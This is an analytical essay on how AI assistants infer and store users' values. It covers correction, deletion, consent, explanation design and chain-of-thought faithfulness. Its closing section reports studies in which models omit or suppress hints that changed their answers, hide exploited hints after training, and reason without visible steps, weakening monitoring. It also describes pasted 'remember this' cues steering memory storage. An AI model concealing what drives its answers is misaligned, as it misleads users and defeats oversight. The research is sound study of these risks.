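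The origin field separates what she said from what the system inferred from it, as *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends for companion chatbots. It should also separate her own words from text she pasted in. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study had pasted a job description, and the system mistook a detail of the job for a fact about the participant. Another had brainstormed for a course called "acting for business", and the system inferred an interest in acting. Pasted text can also trigger storage. When Jarin and colleagues pasted in documents containing phrases such as "remember this", Copilot stored about 25 percentage points more of their invented details, and Claude about 16 points more.

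Confidence is better expressed as an amount of evidence than as a percentage from the model. In Yun and colleagues' study, the model gave 95% confidence that one participant dreaded being shamed, but she said she didn't much care. Requiring a minimum amount of evidence also makes a profile more accurate, but leaves more out. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind the editable lists of interests on Meta's Instagram, which a language model writes from a person's recent activity. Requiring at least three supporting events for each interest raised the share of listed interests that matched a reference list from 69.9% to 77.4%, but cut the share of reference interests that the system found from 46.2% to 28.7%. Under that rule, the woman's entry would have to wait for one more conversation. The threshold should apply to what the assistant uses as well as what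 it displays, because acting on a hidden weak inference would be worse than showing it.

Entries need an expiry date because memory systems tend to keep old ones. In one experiment, *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) told models to keep every old entry that a new message didn't directly contradict, which it says mirrors the bias of real products. Yun and colleagues worry that a profile made during exam stress could record a bad month as a lasting trait. An inference from two conversations shouldn't last for years without new support, even though the woman's values may well stay the same that long. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) describes a memory system that gives each category its own lifetime and shows users why a fact persists or fades. An entry about this afternoon's meeting can expire by tomorrow, while one about a profession can stay until the profession changes.

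### Correcting, deleting, restricting and blocking

People object to inferences for different reasons. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, 22 of the 215 inferences were inaccurate and made the participant uncomfortable, and 15 were accurate but still unwelcome. Correcting an accurate inference makes no sense, and deleting a wrong one lets the system make the same mistake next week. A single switch for all of memory can't serve both cases. The woman needs four separate actions:

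| Action | When she would use it | What the system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The holidays matter to her mother, and she goes along with them | Replace the inference with her statement, and let that outrank later guesses |
| Delete | She no longer wants the assistant to have this information | Remove the entry and everything derived from it |
| Do not use here | It is true, but she is drafting an email to her boss | Keep the entry and ignore it in the areas she names |
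| Do not infer again | She doesn't want the assistant to judge this at all | Stop drawing the conclusion, even from new messages |

A user's correction can be overwritten if the process that made the error keeps running. Guo and colleagues store what users add or remove separately from what the model infers, so that a later update can't silently undo a correction. The system should also keep the user's wording. One participant in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* objected that the model summarised too much and wanted memory to be "user-edited".

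A "Do not use here" option suits people who use one assistant for everything. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Deleting such information everywhere would be excessive for someone who also wants advice about her mother.

When a user blocks an inference, the system must keep a record of what to avoid. A record such as "never infer that this user is religious" reveals nearly as much as the inference itself. Each block should therefore cover a broad category, such as religion and customs, and the company should offer everyone the same list of categories so that a user's choice reveals little about them.

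### Why deletion has to follow the links

Suppose the woman deletes the entry for tradition. The assistant has already used it to write a summary that calls her "close to home and attached to family customs", and has inferred from the summary that she would probably refuse to relocate. The summary and the inference are still stored, and both still bias its advice towards staying. The original messages are also still stored, so the next update can recreate the entry.

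Searching for matching text doesn't solve the problem. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describes a user who reveals their location in two messages and then deletes both. A model can still infer the location from two other messages in the same conversation, and a filter that looks for the city's name would miss those messages. In the woman's case, a message about train times on Sunday mornings might be enough.

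A more reliable method is to record where every claim came from. The entry for tradition would link to the two supporting lines, the summary would link to the entry, and the guess about relocating would link to the summary. When she deletes the entry, the system uses these links to find everything derived from it, removes whatever depended on it alone, and rewrites anything that had other support. It then traces the entry back to the two lines and asks whether to delete them or only exclude them from future inferences, since she may want to keep the conversation.

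This method works for stored text but not for model weights, because there is no record of which message changed which weight. It also can't rule out every way the system could reach the same conclusion again. Deleting every message that hints at her mother would erase much of her history, and she will keep giving new hints as long as she talks about her weekends. If a subject comes up in ordinary conversation, the system needs to block further inferences about it as well as delete the existing ones.

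### From scrutable user models to editable profiles

Systems that explain their models of users are much older than chatbots. Judy Kay called them scrutable, meaning that a user can examine them. Kay (2001), in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, describes Jane, whose electronic newspaper picks stories to suit her. Jane may wonder why it chose a story about a particular film, what a different reader would see, and whether she is missing something. To answer her, the system needs the current value of each part of its model and a record of what led to it, such as her ratings of similar films. Kay built user models that kept these sources, and the links needed for deletion are the same kind of record.

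Jane's newspaper could only show her a list of topics and numbers, but a language model can describe her in ordinary language. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) proposed replacing the hidden numbers in recommendation systems with a short text that both the user and the system can read. When the user edits the text, the recommendations should change too. Most tests of the idea involve films or videos, where it is easier to measure whether an edit worked than with advice about a job.

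Getting people to open such a profile is difficult. Kay's group tested an early version of Tutor, a teaching system that adapted its lessons to each student, with 113 students. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* reports that 29% explored how the system adapted to them, and 27% of those, about nine students, checked what it had included or left out. The group later redesigned the explanations and watched five people use them. Three needed help to find the link, and one never worked out how to reach the profile. Those who reached the explanation could generally understand it, so the main obstacle was finding it. The evidence is old and the groups were small, but the companies whose products could provide better figures haven't provided them. Guo and colleagues report that parts of Meta's system have run for more than a year, but don't say how many people open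 the list.

People who do look at their profile can judge it quickly. In the same work, 393 people rated 7,261 of their listed interests and judged about 88.5% of them accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from videos they had watched without caring about the subject, and 29% from passing interests. Value profiles would need the same kind of correction, since a month of complaints about a manager doesn't show that independence is someone's guiding principle. But Meta's list shows only the top part of what its system uses, so a user can approve every visible entry without seeing the rest.

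Edits change what people see. On average, 79.6% of the interests a user added to the Instagram list were followed by a matching video on the same day. Some of those videos would have appeared anyway, so Guo and colleagues also randomly chose some users and switched off the parts of the system that respond to their additions. The share of added interests with a same-day match fell by 33.5 percentage points. Removing an interest is harder. Compared with the filter already in use, an improved filter reduced the reappearance of removed interests by a relative 11.8% on the same day and 24.0% after four weeks, but some still came back.

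Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026), in *SteerEval*, also found that requests for more of a topic worked more often than requests for less. They edited written profiles of film viewers to make both kinds of request for 94 topics, ranging from genres to upsetting content such as a dog's death. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked 100 films, half of which fitted the topic, before and after each edit. Requests for more moved the rankings in the right direction for 89 topics, and requests for less did so for 76.

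The requests changed the rankings only slightly. The chance that a fitting film ranked above one that didn't fit rose by 4.8 percentage points after a request for more and fell by 2.7 after a request for less. A request to avoid films in which the dog dies had almost no effect. The model often failed to identify which films a request applied to, and when the researchers supplied that information, the changes grew to 13.0 and 16.8 points. A correction to a value profile could fail for the same reason. If the woman writes that tradition matters less to her than her profile indicates, the assistant still has to identify "be home for the holidays" as advice based on tradition.

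One film-ranking method did the opposite of what users asked. It compared the user's profile with film descriptions by the similarity of their embeddings, and "does not want mystery films" is similar to a description of a mystery film. Asking for less of a type of film therefore raised those films by 4.7 points. Assistants that search old chats by similarity could make the same mistake. If a user asks an assistant not to bring up her mother, a saved note of that request could make it more likely to retrieve messages about her mother.

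Editable profiles don't seem to make recommendations much worse. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) found that readable profiles performed about as well as popular systems with hidden ones, though it warns that long profiles tire their readers. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the film a viewer actually watched next usually moved by less than one place among the 50 films of its kind, and by 3.4 places at worst. On Instagram, people liked 11.55% of the videos that matched an interest they had added, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations, but they watched the matching videos for 10% less time. This comparison wasn't randomised, so the videos may differ in other ways. If the pattern is real, a company that earns money from viewing time has a reason to let users' edits lose their effect over time.

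### What to ask about, and what to leave on

Jarin and colleagues propose that consent should depend on sensitivity. An assistant could store low-risk facts freely but would need consent to store riskier ones, and might also require a PIN before retrieving them. This scheme fits values poorly because a value that sounds harmless, such as tradition, may be inferred from something sensitive, such as a religious holiday. A safer rule would give each entry the sensitivity of its most sensitive supporting line, so the woman's entry for tradition would count as information about religion.

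Sensitivity is also only part of what people care about. Monteiro and colleagues asked participants how comfortable they would be, from 1 to 5, if different recipients used each inference:

| Kind of inference | The AI company, to improve chats | Advertisers | Outside tools that act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

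Who would use an inference affected people's comfort more than what the inference was about. They were more comfortable with the company using inferences about their relationships than with advertisers using inferences about their hobbies. Consent to personalised advice therefore shouldn't count as consent to anything else, and sharing an inference with another company should need approval for that company and purpose. The participants were few, mostly young and familiar with AI, and some found it hard to picture tools that act for them. Their answers also varied a good deal within each category, which supports restrictive defaults that users can change rather than outright bans.

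Most companies turn memory on by default. Of the seven assistants with memory that Jarin and colleagues list, only Mistral's has it off. They recommend that regulators encourage opt-in, arguing that European and Californian law already favours collecting less data, but they didn't test what effect it would have. Opt-in would make consent more meaningful, because someone who never touches the settings hasn't agreed to having memory on. But many people who would benefit from memory would never find it, and the company would choose the wording of the prompt that invites them to turn it on.

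A company can offer separate choices for different kinds of memory. Remembering that the woman prefers short answers could reasonably be on from the start. Scoring her values should be off until she agrees, because she is unlikely to expect it from a feature described as memory. The company should preferably ask when she wants advice that would use the scores, so that she can judge the request by what she would get in return. Her answer should hold for similar questions until she changes it, because asking every time would wear her out, as Monteiro and colleagues warn about permissions for every action.

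### Profiles that users carry with them

A profile that takes years to build can keep someone with a company they would rather leave. *The Case for Scrutable, Personal, Long-Term User Models for Information Retrieval* (Kay, 2021) argues for user models that are scrutable, personal and long-term. One way to build them is to let the user keep the profile, on her phone or with a service she chooses, and give assistants access to it. She would then correct a mistake once, and the correction would apply in every assistant that uses the profile. The summaries that people can now paste from one assistant into another are a crude version of this, since they omit the evidence behind the profile and leave a copy with the old assistant.

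The drawback of a single store is that a thief has more to gain from it. At present, a thief who breaks into one company's systems gets only what that company knows about a user. A combined profile might contain her religion, her health, her family quarrels and the arguments most likely to move her, with supporting quotations. An employer or a jealous partner could also pressure her to hand over one file more easily than everything that five companies have inferred about her.

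Sharing less of the profile reduces the risk. Jarin and colleagues suggest keeping highly sensitive memories on the user's own device and releasing only a protected version for each task. When the woman asks about the job, her phone could send the assistant an instruction to give family and tradition extra weight, without sending the other 17 scores or any of her messages. This fits Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method, which uses only two target values per answer. The phone would need a model good enough to choose them. Once the assistant has received the two values, only its provider's promises and the law prevent it from keeping them. The assistant can also rebuild much of the profile from the conversation, so a portable profile gives her a better copy but doesn't prevent other copies from being made.

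### People who never agreed to take part

The woman mentions her mother throughout her chats, but her mother has no account. Yun and colleagues argue that users should be able to see what a system infers about other people through them. This would alert the daughter to the problem but do little for her mother, who can't see the page and might not want her daughter to read an AI's assessment of her.

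Giving the mother the same rights as a user would create new problems. Showing her what the assistant has recorded about her would mean revealing her daughter's private conversations. To find those records, the company would have to search everyone's chats and decide which remarks refer to her and not to someone similar. If her son uses the same assistant, the search would combine his remarks about her with his sister's and produce the profile she wanted to prevent.

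Limits on inference protect the mother better because she doesn't have to do anything. An assistant can remember that the daughter visits her mother on Sundays, which is a fact about the daughter, without scoring the mother's values or recording her politics. If the daughter asks how to break the news about the job, the assistant will have to consider how her mother might react, but it can discard those inferences when the conversation ends. It should never connect mentions of the same person across accounts, and it should leave third parties out of anything it sends. In the email experiment by Jarin and colleagues, Gemini revealed details that included a mother's maiden name, which some banks still ask for as a security question.

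Auditors could test these limits by mentioning an invented mother's distinctive political opinions in passing, then asking about her in a later conversation. If the assistant can describe her politics, it has kept too much information about her.

Shared accounts raise a related problem because one person's messages can end up in another's profile. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, some of the inferences that participants rejected came from someone else using their account. An assistant can't always tell who is typing, but showing a low-confidence entry with the lines that support it at least gives the account holder a chance to notice that she didn't write them.

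### Why defaults have to do most of the work

All of this requires a lot of effort from users. About nine of Kay's 113 students checked what the system had done for them, so a page with 19 values, their evidence and four possible actions will probably attract few regular visitors. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study examined their profiles with interest, but the researchers paid them $20 and set aside 90 minutes. People who most need protection, such as someone in a crisis who talks to an assistant at night, may be the least likely to open the settings.

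This is a good reason not to treat controls as proof of consent, but a weaker reason to leave them out. A person who discovers a serious mistake needs a way to fix it, even if she never opens the page again. A company can also use a few users' corrections to improve its system's inferences about everyone else. Meta, for example, learned from people who reviewed their interests that the most common error was treating what they had watched as what they cared about.

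Everyone else gets the default settings. An assistant could start with value scoring off, no inferences about sensitive subjects, no profiles of other people, and no use of stored information for advertising. When a user turns value scoring on, the assistant could require evidence from several conversations, let entries expire, and use them only for personal advice. The software still has to enforce these defaults. In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, Claude stored none of the invented people's official identifiers and contact details from ordinary chats, but it stored half of them when pasted text contained a cue to remember. Anthropic has changed Claude's memory since then, but the weakness is easy to reproduce in any system that takes instructions from the text it reads.

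Companies also have reasons to choose looser defaults, since a fuller profile makes a product more personal and more valuable to advertisers. Auditors should therefore test for visibility, limits and deletion on accounts that still have the default settings, as most probably do.

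## How explanations affect users' judgement of their own profile

Few users open a settings page, but an assistant can also explain an inference in conversation. It might tell a woman considering a job abroad that it thinks she values tradition because she cooks for her mother's holidays. She can check that reasoning, but it may also persuade her to accept an inference that is wrong.

### Why a claim about oneself is hard to check

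Users can look up a fact, such as how often Paris has hosted the Olympics, to correct an assistant's mistake, but they can't look up their own values. Researchers usually define appropriate reliance as following an AI when it is right and your own judgement when it is wrong, but *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) points out that many everyday decisions have no clear-cut answer. To judge the claim about tradition, the woman has to rely on her memory, and the explanation has just reminded her of the holidays she cooked for rather than the ones she complained about.

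The explanation can also change the values it describes. If she starts to think of herself as someone who keeps traditions, she may turn down the job for that reason, making the claim more accurate. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026), a paper on how AI can infer people's goals from their computer use, cites growing evidence that AI portraits of people's values can shape how they see themselves, even when the portraits are incomplete or flattering. The participant in Yun and colleagues' study who doubted his own answer after reading the AI's reason may be an example.

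People believe good news about themselves more readily than bad. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee (2024) gave 238 people made-up predictions about how they would behave as investors, supposedly produced by AI, astrology or a personality test. Half received favourable predictions and half unfavourable ones. People rated the favourable predictions as significantly more valid, personal, reliable and useful. Those with a more analytical thinking style were not significantly less likely to believe the predictions.

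People also resist changing their view of themselves. *Selective Integration of Social Feedback Promotes a Stable and Positively Biased Self‐Concept* distinguishes the wish for a stable self-image from the wish for a positive one. The wish for stability gives users some protection against bad explanations, but it can also make them reject good ones.

In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and Marshall, 2026), 20 employees of one organisation reviewed AI profiles of how they communicate. The AI had read 90 days of their meeting transcripts and messages, and participants could see the excerpts behind each score. Participants disagreed with the AI and made a clear decision in about 215 reviews. They kept their own rating in 142, chose a middle ground in 42 and adopted the AI's rating in 31. This suggests that people don't usually adopt the AI's rating when they disagree with it,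 at least when they have rated themselves beforehand and can see the evidence.

It is harder to say whether the participants who changed their minds were right to do so. Shang and colleagues regard many of the changes as corrections, and some probably were. One participant realised from the examples that they talked more than they had thought. But others decided they had underrated how structured their communication was. The AI's scores for this trait were well above people's own, so these participants may have accepted them because they were flattering.

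A control group would help to show whether explanations inform users or only persuade them. Researchers could ask people to rate how important a value is to them, then show half of them the AI's real inference with its explanation and the other half a deliberately wrong inference with an equally fluent explanation. Two weeks later, they would ask everyone to rate the value again. If both groups' ratings had moved equally far towards the inferences they were shown, the explanations would be persuading people without informing them.

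### Whether explanations help people reject wrong answers

Most of the evidence comes from tasks with a right answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing functions, which are design steps that make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient that had the most carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions and was right 75% of the time.

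Some participants saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure. Others had to decide for themselves first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. On questions where the AI was wrong, people working without any AI found the right ingredient to remove 49% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw an explanation immediately. Making people decide first, click or wait raised accuracy from 8% to 27% (d = 0.66, a medium to large effect) and reduced agreement with the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48% (d = 0.36), but people still did better on those questions without the AI.

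Language models produce more fluent explanations than this simulated AI did. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 Americans difficult factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional model. The researchers varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both:

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
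|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high even without an explanation because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement in both columns. They also reduced the share of people who said they would ask a follow-up question, from 71.4% to 28.2% when the answer was right and had no links. In asking a follow-up question, the woman might mention that the holidays matter mostly to her mother.

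Explanations don't always increase over-reliance on AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. With explanations from a language model, people agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% when they saw only its answers. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations didn't increase over-reliance, and participants often used evidence passages to catch persuasive but misleading explanations.

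A plausible reason for the difference is that readers in these two tasks could check the reasoning using the material in front of them. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, and the fact-checkers could open the evidence. Users can only partly check a claim about their values this way. The woman can confirm that she cooked for the holiday and may remember why, but nothing on the screen can establish how much the custom matters to her.

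### Asking the user first

An assistant could ask the woman how much family customs matter to her before giving its own view. The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences in effectiveness between deciding first, the button and the delay. People rated the forcing designs as somewhat more complex than immediate explanations (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also liked the forcing designs slightly less, but not significantly so.

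*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) tested a longer version of this idea, in which people worked on an essay before getting access to a language model. When they had enough time, participants who got access late in the task produced a similar number of arguments to those with no access, and their arguments were less one-sided. Thinking first seems to help only when people have enough time, since under time pressure the access may have come too late to be useful.

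Before explaining its profile of a user's values, an assistant could ask her to answer questions about only the values that affect the decision. Each question takes seconds to answer. The explanation could still persuade her, since participants in the study by Yun and colleagues completed the questionnaire before they read the AI's reasons, and some still changed their minds. But she would have a record of her original answers, so she could see how far the explanation had changed her view.

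### Giving reasons for and against

Yun and colleagues propose explanations that include a reason the inference might be wrong, but they didn't test this. In the closest recent test, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five AI-written plans and drafts for writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before judging them, some participants identified the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

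People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the exercise didn't increase their mental workload. But the difference was statistically significant only when compared with the what-if exercise, not with no exercise. After the researchers adjusted for differences among participants and tasks, the odds of an accurate judgement were 55% lower with the assumptions exercise than with no exercise. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the exercise, but the conflicting analyses are a weak basis for using it elsewhere. Users found the what-if exercise more helpful even though they accepted more faulty drafts with it, which is another reason not to choose a design by its ratings.

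An assistant that disagrees with users may lose some of their goodwill. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an "objective" assistant significantly lower on respect than an ordinary one or either of two flattering ones. A company that measures success by user satisfaction could easily drop the reasons against an inference, especially when the inference is a compliment. Lee's results suggest that users most need those reasons when the inference is a compliment.

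### Showing confidence

In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, adding a confidence figure to an explanation didn't significantly improve on the explanation alone. On the LSAT questions, showing the AI's probabilities instead of only its answers led people to correct 7.5 percentage points more of its wrong answers, but also to accept 7.5 points fewer of its right ones. People became more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), some earlier experiments found that percentages improved performance or trust, but people can find them hard to interpret and act on.

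More detailed displays can have side effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking the uncertainty of each token (a word or part of a word) made people agree with the AI more but did not help them detect its errors. A single uncertainty rating for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Rating the individual relations in an answer did the same and led people to click fewer links and search the web less.

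That loss of confidence could be useful on a quiz, but it is a worrying side effect when the subject is a person's own values. A percentage is also hard to interpret. "90% sure that you value tradition" could be a prediction of the user's questionnaire answer, a judgement about the evidence, or just a number the model wrote. Stating the amount of evidence instead avoids this ambiguity.

### Linking to the lines in the chat

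There is better evidence for providing links to sources. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding sources to a wrong answer without an explanation reduced agreement by 10 points. It also raised the average time per question from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the answer was wrong, people who clicked got 37.0% of questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who had links and didn't click. Some of this gap may come from differences between people who click and people who don't. An assistant should therefore quote the relevant line, so that users can see it without clicking.

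The sources in that experiment were also mostly accurate and came from outside the model. A line quoted from a chat, by contrast, is chosen by the model, and it proves that the user said something but not what the model infers from it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can increase trust even when they give weak support, so a quotation from the user's own messages could be especially convincing.

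Personal details can influence people without making them like or trust the assistant less. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an assistant that used personal context changed people's decisions and raised their average rating of its influence from 4.46 to 5.20. Their ratings of its quality, likeability and trustworthiness didn't change significantly. The selection of messages would be fairer if it showed one that doesn't fit the inference beside one that does. If the woman once wrote that she would happily skip the holiday, she should see that message too.

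### Striking out evidence

A user who thinks the AI has misread a message could cross it out and see how the inference changes. If the woman crosses out the holiday, only her Sunday visits support the claim about tradition, and the assistant might withdraw it. She would then see how much the claim depended on one remark, which a fixed explanation can't show her.

Yun and colleagues suggest editable evidence of this kind, and *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* describes research in which users wanted to reshape the system's picture of them, not just accept or reject it. But the benefit remains unmeasured. In *Editable XAI* (2026), 14 people used related tools to edit the rules behind an AI's decisions, but the study mainly aimed to learn what help they needed. Shang and colleagues let participants flag unrepresentative excerpts but tested the AI's responses using the original profiles, so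 the experiment couldn't show whether the flags improved anything.

Removing evidence from a profile takes effort, since users have to read it first. It may also make the profile less accurate, because people who prefer flattering descriptions may cross out the lines that embarrass them and keep the rest. The profile would then describe the person they want to be, which may be what they want from a coach but could mislead them when they are making a decision. An assistant could let users say whether a line is false, unrepresentative or something they don't want it to use, and revise its estimate only in the first two cases.

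### Two explanations of the same inference

Here is a poor explanation of the inference about tradition:

> Family tradition is central to who you are. You keep up the holiday traditions for your mother because honouring your roots guides everything you do. Confidence: 95%.

This one is better:

> You may value tradition. In two conversations this autumn, you mentioned spending Sundays at your mother's and cooking for a holiday. But you also wrote, "She'd be so hurt if I didn't," so you may be doing it mainly for her. Would you keep the holiday if she didn't mind?

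The poor version flatters her, infers an identity from two remarks, and attributes a motive she never mentioned. The better one includes the evidence, another possible interpretation, and a question whose answer could show which interpretation is right.

An explanation in the second person, such as "You may value tradition", is also easier for users to contradict than one in the first person, which already sounds like their own thought. The study by Yun and colleagues used first-person explanations. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), a study of an AI that rewrites people's accounts of their feelings in a more positive light, one participant compared such first-person narration to someone presuming to understand them completely. Another objected that the model "knows nothing about me beyond the written text".

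The better explanation is also longer, and nobody has tested whether it leads to more accurate profiles. Its final question would be more useful if the assistant asked it before offering any interpretation, though the woman might then wonder why it was asking.

### When a bad month becomes a trait

Suppose a student talks to an assistant for three weeks before her finals. She writes about grades, cancels plans with friends and says she has no time for fun. The assistant infers that she values achievement far more than pleasure. In the summer, she asks whether to travel or take an internship, and it recommends the internship because she has "always put success first".

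A summary of a user's values may cite only real messages and still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. A value holds across situations, so evidence from a single situation can't establish it. A student whose messages suggest little interest in pleasure may care a great deal about it and have postponed it until July. Yun and colleagues warn that users may begin to see themselves through such summaries and take them as verdicts. They consider the risk greatest for people in transition, such as adolescents and young adults choosing a career.

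The assistant's profile of the student could also reinforce itself. If she takes the internship and talks about work all summer, she gives the assistant more evidence that work is what she cares about. This is plausible, but the experiments described here haven't demonstrated it. Lee proposed future research on whether AI predictions about people become self-fulfilling.

The study by Yun and colleagues couldn't separate passing states from lasting values either, because participants' chats covered only about 24 days on average, and one person's covered just a week. To test for this problem, researchers could score students' chats and give them the questionnaire before, during and after an exam period. If the AI's scores rose and fell with the exams while the students' own answers stayed the same, the scores would be reflecting stress rather than values.

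Until then, an assistant can at least limit its descriptions to a specific period. "In the three weeks before your exams, you mostly wrote about grades" is accurate and doesn't imply that the student is usually like that. The assistant could wait to call something a value until it has evidence from several separate months and more than one area of life. But new users would then go without a value profile for some time, and people who use an assistant only in a crisis might never get one.

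A system that waits for consistent evidence before changing a profile should still be able to change it, because some people do have different priorities after a difficult year. Yun and colleagues want systems to show values as developing over time, and suggest prompts such as "what changed since last week?" Weekly changes are more likely to reflect moods than values, so a question every few months would probably be more informative and less annoying.

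### The case against friction in routine work

These steps take up users' time even when the inference is right. If someone asks an assistant 40 routine questions a day, a 30-second delay before each answer adds up to 20 minutes. Yun and colleagues consider friction essential for AI companions but acknowledge that tools for productive work may need to be quick and consistent.

The results of Buçinca and colleagues support this objection more than their main finding suggests. Across all questions, including the three-quarters the AI got right, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing steps and 56% without. Forcing steps helped a lot when the AI was wrong, but that gain almost disappeared in the total, perhaps because people also second-guessed good suggestions. As AI gets more accurate, there will be fewer errors for forcing steps to help users catch, but the steps will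 take just as long.

The benefit also varied with how much people enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy it more and from 3% to 6% among people who enjoy it less. The second increase was not statistically significant.

Much routine work doesn't involve values. If an assistant wrongly infers that a user likes short emails, she can see the mistake in the draft and fix it in a few seconds. Asking her to reflect on the evidence first would take more of her time than fixing the draft.

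But the woman might use the same work assistant to format a spreadsheet and to draft her resignation, so friction should depend on the decision rather than the product. The assistant could skip it when the profile doesn't affect the answer or when she can easily undo the result. It could ask her first when an inference about her values might change a decision that is hard to reverse.

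## Whether explanations still show what a more capable model is doing

When an assistant explains its answer, it can quote the right messages, express doubt, end with a good question and still be wrong about what produced the answer. Suppose it tells the woman considering a job abroad that it advised her to stay because of her Sundays with her mother. She finds this convincing, but the advice may have come from something the explanation leaves out, such as an entry in the assistant's memory that she dislikes risk.

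An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to the reader, and faithful if it names what caused the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 definition of a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". The paper also says a model can fall short of this by giving a reason that played no part in its answer, or by leaving out something that did. The woman would find an omission harder to catch, because everything on her screen could be true.

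Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Some companies release only a summary of it. Because the chain of thought is itself text generated by the model, researchers need experiments to find out how well it matches the process behind the answer.

### What models leave out when a hint changes their answer

In the standard experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, so researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint, as faithful reasoning would.

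In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer in their test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length isn't a sign that a chain of thought is complete.

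Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 exam questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest.

The reasoning was least faithful about the hints that most resemble a user profile. It acknowledged 53.9% of hints about what the user believed and 35.5% of hints that pointed to an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. An inferred memory entry resembles both kinds of hint because it is an earlier conclusion about what the user thinks.

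These percentages depend a good deal on how the cases are classified. Young had earlier classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about the user's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely above chance.

Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models recognise the influence but suppress it in their answers. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the answer usually won't see the influence acknowledged.

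### Whether capability and training make reasoning more faithful

DeepSeek's newer model did far better in Young's test than DeepSeek-R1 did in Anthropic's, but the two studies used different scoring, so the gap is only tentative evidence of progress. Across the 12 models he tested, Young found that model family and training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did.

Training can make a model's explanations more or less faithful. In the Anthropic study, rewarding models for correct answers made their reasoning only modestly more faithful, and the gains soon levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, the hints appeared in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Developers can also train for faithfulness directly. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes how the tests could serve as training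 goals, and Young cites work in which such training narrowed the gap. However, a model trained this way might learn to mention obvious hints but still leave out subtler influences.

Whether a model acknowledges an influence also depends on the kind of influence. Young describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this pattern holds elsewhere, personalised models may rarely acknowledge the influence of a user's profile, because profile entries are meant to be helpful.

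More capable models also need to write down less of their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs on models before their release. It finds that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without writing out any steps that would take a strong student of competition mathematics about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for models the institute had tested earlier.

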